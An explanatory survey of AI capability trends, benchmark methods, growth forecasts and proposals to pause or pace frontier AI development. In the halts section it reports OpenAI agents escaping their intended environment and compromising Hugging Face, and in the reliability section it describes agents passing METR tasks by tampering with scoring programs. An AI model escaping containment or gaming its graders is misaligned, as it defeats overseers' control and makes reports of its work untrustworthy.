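# AI progress, economic abundance and whether AI development can be halted

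## The claims in dispute and the terms they use

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do work people otherwise do by thinking, such as translating, programming or planning. Most of the current dispute concerns large general-purpose models like those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build the strongest ones. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, these models have gone from drafting paragraphs to finishing long pieces of work with little supervision. Many of the people who build them expect them to become much more capable, and say that AI, combined with robots, will soon make societies several times richer. Some of them also say that development is moving too fast to be safe.

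In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, predicts much faster economic growth and "a world of abundance", and then calls on the industry to improve its models more slowly.

### Three questions and how they connect

The dispute is over whether AI will keep improving fast, whether that would make people much richer, and whether companies and states could stop development if they wanted to. People tend to answer these three questions together, but each needs its own evidence.

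Fast AI progress does not necessarily bring economic abundance. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey of economists that ran from October 2025 to February 2026. The economists expected AI in 2030 to be far more capable than it was at the time of the survey, but they expected US output and labor force participation to stay close to their historical trends. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) think an explosion in capabilities is already happening, yet they call growth above 10 percent a year extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years.

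The case for economic abundance depends more on rapid AI progress than the reverse. Daron Acemoglu of MIT, a Nobel laureate and one of the best-known sceptics, said in an interview with Lichtenberg (2026), *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, that very large gains from automation would need something close to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do. Doubts about rapid progress are therefore grounds to doubt abundance too, but someone who accepts rapid progress would still have to make most of the economic argument.

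Wealth and speed affect whether AI development can be stopped, but in opposite directions. The expected wealth is a reason to race. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a chapter of the president's annual economic report, pairs a forecast of "significant boosts to productivity and growth" with the president's promise that America will win the AI race. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) calls AI a "glittering prize" that civilization would find very hard to restrain. Forecasts of wealth can encourage a race even if they are wrong, because a government will race if it expects its rival to become ten times richer.

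Fast AI progress is a reason to slow down, because a model's safeguards have to be ready before the model is. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter warning that society may need "the option to buy time". The letter's opening attributes the urgency to the leading companies' belief that they could be close to automating AI research. The letter adds that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The commentator Zvi reproduces the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

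### How wide the growth claims are

Published claims about AI's effect on growth vary widely. At the low end, Acemoglu (2024), in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, estimates that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66 percent over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. At the high end, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, writes in "Situational Awareness", as quoted by Moll and Imas, that growth could reach "30%/year and beyond" in the decade ahead.

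Some of that gap comes from comparing unlike things. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists 14 estimates, some of productivity, some of national output and some of world output. The estimates also rest on different assumptions. One of the 30 percent figures is a model's output under its default settings, and the model's lead author, Ege Erdil, has said that he does not personally predict such growth for the United States within ten years. The time frame also matters. Moll and Imas confine their doubts to the next 10 to 15 years and decline to argue about 2080 or 2100, so a person could agree with them and still expect an economic explosion later in the century.

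### How developers train a frontier model and put it to work

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. GPT-4 was a frontier model in March 2023 but is now far behind the frontier.

Developers start with a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. They split enormous amounts of text into short fragments called tokens and train the network to predict each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, a program adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct tokens more probable. Over trillions of tokens, the network learns a great deal of grammar, factual knowledge, programming and reasoning, because all of these help it predict text. In a further stage, called reinforcement learning, the network attempts tasks such as fixing a fault in a program. A grader scores the attempts, and the training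 program adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behavior more likely.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common rule of thumb for the text-prediction stage is six operations per parameter per token, so a network with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10^24 operations. Developers can increase compute by using more chips or training for longer. They can also find methods that reach the same ability with less compute, which is called algorithmic progress. The distinction matters to anyone who wants to restrain development, because inspectors can count chips more easily than they can detect better methods.

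A trained model only turns input into output. To make it an agent, developers wrap it in a program that gives it a goal and tools, such as a web browser and a terminal for running code. The model writes out its next step, the program carries it out and feeds back the result, and this repeats until the task is done or something stops it. A company can run many copies at once. In a 2023 debate with the economist Matt Clancy (Clancy and Besiroglu, *The Great Inflection?*), Tamay Besiroglu, a researcher on AI and growth, emphasizes that "digital workers" are computations on chips, so investors can multiply them by spending money, which nobody can do with the human workforce.

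### What GDP and productivity measure

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the final goods and services a country produces in a year. Statisticians count only final goods and services so that the flour in a loaf of bread, for example, isn't counted twice. Real GDP is GDP adjusted for price changes, and gross world product is the combined GDP of all countries.

GDP measures production, and much of human welfare lies outside it. It leaves out unpaid work at home and free time, and GDP per person doesn't show how income is distributed. GDP can also miss the gain when something becomes free. Suppose a family used to pay a lawyer $500 for a simple will and now gets an equally good one from a chatbot at almost no cost. The family is better off by nearly $500, yet recorded spending on wills has dropped. In principle, price statistics should capture the fall in the price of wills,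 so that real output holds up. In practice, statisticians often treat the free product as unrelated to the paid one and miss the gain. Moll and Imas accept that GDP may miss part of what AI does for people. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026) makes the more basic complaint that almost all economists studying AI ask how much it could raise productivity, and few ask what people would want the extra output for.

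Abundance means a large and lasting fall in the real cost of most goods and services, enough to raise ordinary people's living standards several times over. This differs from fast GDP growth, because an economy could grow tenfold without abundance if a few owners kept the gains, or if software became nearly free while housing and care stayed expensive.

Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output that the quantities of labor and capital don't explain, so economists calculate it as a remainder. Suppose that in one year output grows by 3 percent, capital (machines and buildings) by 3 percent, and hours worked by 1 percent. If owners of capital receive 40 percent of income and workers receive 60 percent, capital accounts for 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 percentage points of growth and labor for 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 points. The remaining 1.2 points are TFP growth, which includes the effects of better techniques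 and organization as well as any errors in measuring output, capital and labor.

A TFP forecast is therefore not a GDP forecast. A country that fills its land with data centers adds capital, and its GDP can rise even if TFP does not. Higher TFP also makes new investment more profitable, and that investment raises output further. Acemoglu's forecast of a 0.66 percent rise in TFP corresponds to a GDP rise of 1.1 to 1.6 percent over the decade, according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* The GDP figure is roughly double the TFP figure but still very small.

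### Growth rates as doubling times

A growth rate is easier to picture as the time output takes to double. The exact doubling time in years is ln 2 divided by ln(1 + g), where g is the annual growth rate as a decimal. For low rates, 70 divided by the percentage rate is close enough.

| Annual growth | Years to double | Output after 15 years | Output after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 1.3 times today's | 1.8 times |
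| 3% | 23 | 1.6 times | 2.4 times |
| 4.7% | 15 | 2 times | 4 times |
| 10% | 7.3 | 4.2 times | 17 times |
| 15% | 5 | 8 times | 66 times |
| 30% | 2.6 | 51 times | about 2,600 times |

The 2 percent row matches the US record. Output per head has grown steadily at about that rate for 150 years, as the economist Charles Jones (2026) notes in *AI与我们的经济未来*, the Chinese edition of an article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. (Total US output has grown faster, at about 3 percent since 1947, because the population also grew.) Growth of 2 percent a year makes people nearly 20 times richer over 150 years. At 30 percent, that would take a little over 11 years. Adding Acemoglu's 0.07 percentage points to a 2 percent trend shortens the doubling time from 35 years to about 34.

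Moll and Imas recommend starting with the level, by deciding how much richer people will be in 15 years, and then working out the growth rate. Predicting that people will be twice as rich sounds bold to most people, but it requires growth of only 4.7 percent a year. If growth stays at 2 percent for the first five years, doubling by year 15 requires about 6 percent in each of the remaining ten.

Some East Asian countries have grown at rates above 10 percent while catching up with richer ones. The 15 percent row is close to the most extreme scenario for 2030 in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a paper from Anthropic's research institute (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026). The Bennett School of Public Policy compares that pace to China's quarter-century boom, but the comparison is, if anything, too mild, because China averaged nearer 10 percent. Much of China's growth also came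 from adopting techniques that already existed elsewhere, which a country at the technological frontier cannot do.

Explosive growth means growth of world output of about 30 percent a year or more, roughly ten times the recent rate. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, count a year as explosive if real gross world product exceeds 130 percent of its highest level in any earlier year. Measuring from the earlier peak excludes recoveries. If a disaster cut world output from 100 to 70 and output rose to 95 the next year, it would have grown 36 percent but would still be below its level before the disaster. In the debate with Clancy, Besiroglu instead required ten times the past century's growth rate for at least a decade, which Clancy took to mean about 20 percent a year. Under that definition, a single year of growth above 30 percent would not be enough.

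### Halts, pauses and pacing

Calls to restrain AI differ in what they would stop and for how long. A halt is an indefinite stop to training more capable models. A pause is the same stop for a stated time or until a stated condition is met. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities without stopping it.

Public discussion often blurs the terms "pause", "halt" and "moratorium". In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked in an open letter for a six-month break in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. That is a pause, but ITPro's *Tech pioneers call for six-month pause of "out-of-control" AI development* also describes it as a call for a "halt". In an October 2025 statement, the institute asked for a prohibition on superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely and strong public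 support for building it. The AI Safety Newsletter called this a moratorium. It has the form of a pause on one kind of AI because it includes conditions for lifting the ban, but it would work as a halt if nobody could ever meet them.

Amodei proposes pacing, which he states in his essay "does not mean halting model training". The employees ask for less in their letter. They request work on the tools for a coordinated slowdown but, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out, they don't call for a stop or a pause.

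Stopping the training of models also differs from stopping their release. In 2026 Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with US export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 (Fortune, 2026). Both companies had already trained those models. Holding back a finished model protects the public from misuse and costs the developer revenue, but it need not slow progress at the frontier, because the developer can keep using the model internally, including for research on the next one.

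Interruptions to development itself have been narrower, involving single companies and their own models rather than the whole industry. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier-model work in the summer of 2026, after its agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed a training delay of its own in November.

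### Infeasible and undesirable

"We can't stop AI" and "we shouldn't stop AI" are separate claims, and either could be true without the other, but people often conflate them. Whether a halt is feasible depends on what rivals would do and whether anyone could detect cheating. Whether it is desirable depends on the benefits people would lose by waiting and the dangers they would avoid.

Amodei has argued against a slowdown on grounds of both feasibility and desirability. In the January essay, he calls stopping, or even substantially slowing, "fundamentally untenable" because if one company held back, others would build the technology almost as fast, and if all the democracies held back, authoritarian states would carry on. He heads a company that sells the technology, but whether this feasibility claim is true depends on how the rivals would behave. In the September essay, he argues that a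 slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the risks of stronger ones. This objection is about desirability and would hold even if every laboratory in the world had agreed to stop.

Infeasibility also comes in degrees. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a consensus among American developers that no single lab can risk slowing down alone, which leaves open whether they could all slow down together. The employees' letter says that the world lacks the tools for coordinated pacing "today", but governments could pay for such tools. Erdil and Besiroglu give a more lasting reason for doubt. Restraint strong enough to prevent explosive growth would generally need durable global coordination, perhaps with control over many scattered developers,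 while better chips and methods keep making training cheaper. On that reasoning, a one-year pause among a few companies would be much easier to achieve than a permanent worldwide halt, so evidence that such a halt is infeasible is only weak evidence against a pause.

The two claims are connected in one case. If only the more careful developers would honor a pause, the less careful ones would take the lead, and attempting a pause could leave everyone worse off than not attempting one. A person can therefore consistently support a pause that binds every major developer and oppose one that binds only their own country.

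## How fast AI capabilities are advancing

Hopes of abundance and worries about speed both start from how fast AI is improving. Ability has no natural unit, so researchers measure it indirectly, for example by the length of task a model can finish or the price of reaching a given test score. On these measures, progress has been fast, and faster since 2024 than before. It is harder to tell how much of this progress carries over to ordinary work.

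### Time horizons

The best-known measure comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI agents. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that it completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method:

1. METR assembles self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity whose results a program can score.
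2. It pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses experts' estimates.
3. The AI agent attempts each task six times.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task, and reads off the length at which that chance is 50 percent. Reading the same curve at 80 percent gives a stricter horizon.

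The curve has the form p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b), where p is the chance of success, t is the task's length, h is the 50 percent horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 gives an 80 percent horizon of h × 4^(−1/b). If b is 0.8, the 80 percent horizon is between a sixth and a fifth of the 50 percent horizon.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. Agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at that length is an average, and results vary widely between tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

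Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives these values from METR's data file, read in October 2026:

| Model | Release | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | Dec 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Feb 2026 | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes |
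| GPT-5.4 | Mar 2026 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | Apr 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours |

METR estimates that the 50 percent horizon has doubled about every 129 days since 2023, or grown roughly sevenfold a year. After enlarging its set of tasks in January, METR (2026) estimated a slower rate for the whole period since 2019, with the horizon doubling about every 196 days, or growing between three- and fourfold a year.

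The table stops in April because METR was running out of long tasks. Only 5 of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and METR calls any measurement above that length unreliable. The lengths of the long tasks are also uncertain, because METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 that take eight hours or more. In November METR published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that some abilities were still growing exponentially. Earlier that month METR (2026) had judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks".

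Outside checks suggest that METR's estimate of the growth rate is more reliable than its estimates of the time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis while allowing for errors in the human timings. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but a systematic timing error as large as the spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR's strongest professionals did the hardest tasks, a bias that remains untested.

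Multiplying task length by a given factor doesn't always increase difficulty by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks barely get harder for AI between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, then get steadily harder. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes some of the early growth in time horizons less impressive, but not the growth since mid-2025, because the leading models could by then already complete tasks longer than 30 minutes with 50 percent success.

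### One scale for many benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems with a scoring rule. According to the research group Epoch AI, most benchmarks are useful for only one to three years because models' scores approach the maximum. Tests that distinguished between the models of 2023 are too easy to do so for those of 2026, and nearly every early model would have scored zero on a test hard enough for today's models.

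The Epoch Capabilities Index gets around this by linking tests through the models that took more than one of them. Suppose one model took an easy test and a medium one, and another took the medium test and a hard one. Their results on the shared test show how far apart the models are, which helps to place the easy and hard tests on the same scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) sets out the statistics. Each model has an ability A, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope s. The expected score is 1 / (1 + e^(−s(A − D))), and the values of A, D and s are those that best fit all the known scores at once. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

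Epoch AI finds that the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. OpenAI released the first reasoning models that month. Developers train these models by reinforcement learning to work through many written steps before answering. At 14 points a year, the highest score rises by the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 about every 17 months. Claude Fable 5 scored 162 in June 2026. By late October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared the lead, ahead of two models at 166 (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

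Small differences on this index mean little. The 90 percent interval for Fable 5 spans more than six points, and two Epoch publications give Fable 5.1 different scores, 164 and 166. A single score also hides uneven abilities. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra a record 170 on mathematics but only 164 on software engineering, where Fable 5.1 had 167. Most of the benchmarks that cover a long enough period are in programming and mathematics, so Epoch AI cautions that the speed-up since 2024 may be smaller on tasks that are harder to check.

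### The falling price of a given score

In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. For example, scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents a question.

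That 750-fold drop is much steeper than the average of 13-fold a year, which would be about 47-fold over 18 months. Even at the average rate, a $1,000 job would cost about $6 after two years, if the required quality stayed the same.

Users often want better quality than last year's, though, and the best models remain expensive. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) says that many tasks "already can't justify paying for Fable 5.2". New abilities appear first at high prices, and cheap models then make them widely available.

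### Tests closer to real work

Most coding benchmarks count a change to a program as correct if it passes the program's automated tests. The people who maintain a software project also want code that others can read and that follows the project's conventions. According to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark.

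The coding company Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026 to test models against that stricter standard, whether a maintainer would accept the change into the project. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1 percent, the best result in the comparison Anthropic published in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. So the strongest coding models still fail this test about half the time.

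Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave six models 11 tasks from the work of Epoch AI's staff, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards they apply to people. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with an average of 65 percent. The scores include partial credit, so an article that meets two-thirds of the requirements still needs someone to finish it. Hong (2026) repeated the exercise with newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none of the six met Epoch's standard for an employee.

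Other tests of professional work give a similar picture of high but patchy ability:

- GDPx, which Kan and colleagues built with 14 specialist data companies, has 206 tasks in fields such as law, finance and chip design. GPT-6.2 Astra leads overall but is weak at software engineering. The makers picked fields where they expect frontier models to matter most, so a high score says little about the economy as a whole.
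- ORGWorld simulates nine-hour workdays in which duties change and the agent has to follow the organization's rules. Fable 5.2 completed 69.6 percent of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4 percent, but 13 of the 18 models completed fewer than 20 percent, according to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026).
- OSWorld 2.0 tests whether a model can operate ordinary computer programs. OpenAI reports 72.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra at roughly 40 minutes a task, against 65.7 percent at roughly 75 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

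People usually work with AI rather than handing everything over to it. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a small METR pilot, tested this kind of work by randomly assigning participants to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and giving them eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result. Anthropic released the two models only four months apart. However, the pilot covered a single task, and one where performance could be measured by timing the script.

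Ethan Mollick (2026) concludes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the newest models are "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He adds that using a computer is only one part of most jobs.

### Mathematical proofs

The best AI results of 2026 came from mathematics. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge found it with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). He guided the approach until Claude, in his words, "far outpaced me near the finish line".

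The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks that each step follows from earlier ones. People can trust such a proof without reading all of it, as long as they confirm that the theorem stated at the top is the right one. Lean's community certified the proof the next day.

That October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems even slightly better approximations are out of practical reach. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, thinks the proof introduces a completely new construction, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in *The Mathocalypse* (2026).

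A common doubt about AI test scores is that the answers may have been in the model's training data. That doubt doesn't apply to these proofs, because nobody had an answer to the Riemann hypothesis for a model to memorize. The proofs also show that models can produce original work at the top of a difficult field.

Mathematics is unusually favorable to AI, though. A proof checker can check proofs reliably with very little computation, so developers can use it to train a model, and the model can use it to discard thousands of bad attempts. The proofs are therefore strong evidence about AI's capabilities on tasks where a machine can test the answer, but much weaker evidence about other tasks, such as writing a business plan.

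### Worn-out tests, cheating and reliability

Some benchmark scores are unreliable. In February 2026, OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified, a cleaned-up version of SWE-bench, was no longer useful because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Mantell and Stewart report that Epoch reviewed eight more benchmarks in October, found three flawed, verified one, and had too little information to judge the other four. Faulty tests can lower scores as well as raise them, so they don't show that progress is an illusion, and the trend doesn't depend on any single benchmark.

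Cheating is a bigger problem for METR's measure. An agent cheats when it gets a passing score without doing the task, for instance by tampering with the scoring program. Metavert reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, METR's reviewers judged at least 16 percent of apparent successes illegitimate. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR gave up on producing a reliable number. The model's horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left out the runs with cheating, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success.

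Reliability matters most when an agent works unsupervised. If each step of a job succeeds 95 percent of the time, a chain of 20 steps succeeds only 36 percent of the time. In the table above, the 80 percent horizons are roughly four to ten times shorter than the 50 percent ones. METR doesn't publish a 99 percent horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks. A rough extrapolation of the fitted curve for Mythos Preview puts its 99 percent horizon at three to four minutes, far shorter than its 50 percent horizon.

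Low reliability matters much less when results are easy to check, because the agent can try again until something passes. But retrying doesn't help with tasks that a model always fails, which made up a third of the tasks near GPT-5's horizon.

### From checkable tasks to messy jobs

METR's tasks are cleaner than most jobs because they come with clear instructions and need no knowledge of the company or the people involved. METR therefore compares an eight-hour task to what a new hire or outside contractor could do in a day, which is less than an experienced employee would do. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when graders judge the work as a whole instead of running automated tests.

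The November update tested judgment directly. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In the same month, Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis.

Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares AI time horizons inferred from benchmarks with horizons based on data OpenAI and Google have published on how well AI does the work their own staff give it. At 80 percent success, the benchmark horizons for the same models are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the frontier as a whole, Naam extrapolates a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours in September 2026, compared with internal figures of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

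The comparison has weaknesses. Naam converted the benchmark horizons from Epoch's index. METR didn't measure them, and some fall in the range where METR distrusts its own numbers. Naam also considers the objection that some requests inside a company may be impossible. If 15 percent of them are, an agent has to succeed on 94 percent of the rest to reach 80 percent overall, so the measured horizon shrinks sharply even if the agent is good. Still, a gap of more than thirtyfold is too large to dismiss, and it agrees with Epoch's experience of its own work.

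How far everyday work will trail the benchmarks depends on whether the gap stays constant. If horizons on messy work also double every 129 days, a 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or a lag of a little under two years. METR's follow-up work in other domains supports a constant gap, since it found similar exponential trends at different levels. Naam thinks the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicted. If that continued, the lag could grow to many years. Four months of data from one company can't settle whether the gap is widening, but more data of this kind could.

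### Earlier forecasts and what happened

Forecasters have erred in both directions. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. It predicted early milestones too soon. Commenters in *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a thread on the forum LessWrong, noted that the scenario had SWE-bench scores reaching 85 percent in the summer of 2025, when they were actually about 75 percent, and that its faster curve put the 80 percent horizon at four hours by the end of that year. GPT-5.2 reached 66 minutes in December, and Mythos Preview was still only at 3.1 hours the following April.

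Ryan Greenblatt had thought it plausible that AI would reach a 50 percent time horizon of eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5 reached just over two hours, and in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt concluded that progress was somewhat, but not much, faster than the historical rate. Six months later, Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours.

Since then, forecasts have more often been too low than too high. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, forecast a 50 percent horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20 percent chance that it would be under about 15 hours. Within weeks Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Mythos Preview passed 15 hours in April.

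A narrower forecast underestimated progress by more. Researchers measured the length of tasks that models can do without writing out any reasoning, and predicted from data up to April 2026 that this would exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* concludes that the figure for Astra is probably already 15 to 40 minutes.

The latest argument over *AI 2027* is about which evidence to use. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) says he thinks events are several months ahead of the scenario. He bases this on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which found that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before. Naam calculates that the scenario's horizons are more than 110 times those inside OpenAI and Google. Both could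 be right, because Mowshowitz is looking at how fast models improve and Naam at how much everyday work they can complete reliably.

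## What drives AI progress, and AI that does AI research

How long AI can keep improving at its recent pace depends on chips, research, data and money, any of which can run short. AI has also begun to do some of the research. If this work makes AI better at research, progress could keep speeding up without more chips or staff.

### Chips, methods, data and money

Researchers define effective compute as training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better algorithms. If a developer uses twice as many operations as last year, and its methods need only a quarter as many for the same result, its effective compute has grown eightfold.

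Ho and colleagues used their common scale for benchmarks to compare the compute that earlier and later models needed to reach the same ability. In December 2025 they estimated that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed by a factor of about six each year. At that rate, matching a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 next year and 3 × 10^24 the year after.

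Other estimates are lower. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, cites a threefold gain a year since 2012. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools four estimates and gets about 2.5-fold a year, with a plausible range of 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold. The 13-fold annual fall in the price of a given benchmark score is a different quantity, because that price also falls when chips get cheaper.

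Outsiders have mostly had to guess how much compute frontier models take. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that public estimates have typically been too high. About 30,000 chips could do 10^26 operations in three months if each did 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform* that Kaplan's count covers reinforcement learning as well as text prediction. Kaplan's claim allows for exceptions, and a reply in the same thread suggests that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have taken more.

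Kaplan concludes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. Whitfill and colleagues, whose estimate Tadepalli uses, give it a smaller role: 46 percent of the growth in METR's time horizons, with more compute accounting for the rest. Kaplan has seen the real numbers for one company, while outside researchers have to rely on public estimates of compute. If those estimates were too high mainly for recent models, outsiders have credited chips with gains that came from better methods, and even the sixfold figure could be too low. (Low training compute is also awkward for treaties that would set a compute threshold.)

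Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because finding better methods takes experiments. To test a change to the training method, a researcher trains two small models, one with the change and one without, and compares them. If the change helps, the researcher tries it on larger models, because many improvements disappear at scale. A company that trains its final model on a modest number of chips can therefore need many more for the experiments that lead to it.

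Data is harder to measure. Text prediction needs good text, and the internet has a limited amount. Reinforcement learning needs tasks and graders, which developers can create, at least when a machine can check the answer. Some algorithmic progress consists of using data better. For example, removing duplicated web pages from the training text improves a model without requiring more chips.

Money pays for the other drivers of AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate when he wrote in 2026. Even without AI that does AI research, more revenue buys more compute, which makes better models, which bring in more revenue.

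### What could slow progress without a policy

The world's AI computing capacity has doubled about every seven months since 2022, according to an Epoch AI figure that Davidson and colleagues cite. Five more years at that rate would multiply it by about 380.

Electricity for data centers will not grow nearly that fast. The International Energy Agency expects data centers to double their electricity use to about 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, with AI facilities accounting for about three-quarters of the increase (Asianet Newsable, *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, 2026). Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland would need far more power than their grids can now supply, and developers will not build all of them. Even if AI facilities used ten times as much electricity in 2030 as in 2025, chips would have to do 38 times as much work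 per unit of electricity for computing capacity to stay on its recent trend, so growth in capacity will probably slow before then.

The agency also lists shortages of power equipment, memory and chip packaging, the step that joins a processor to stacks of very fast memory. Without that memory, a processor spends most of its time waiting for data, so a shortage of memory or packaging limits the number of finished AI chips. Manufacturers can build more plants, but that takes years.

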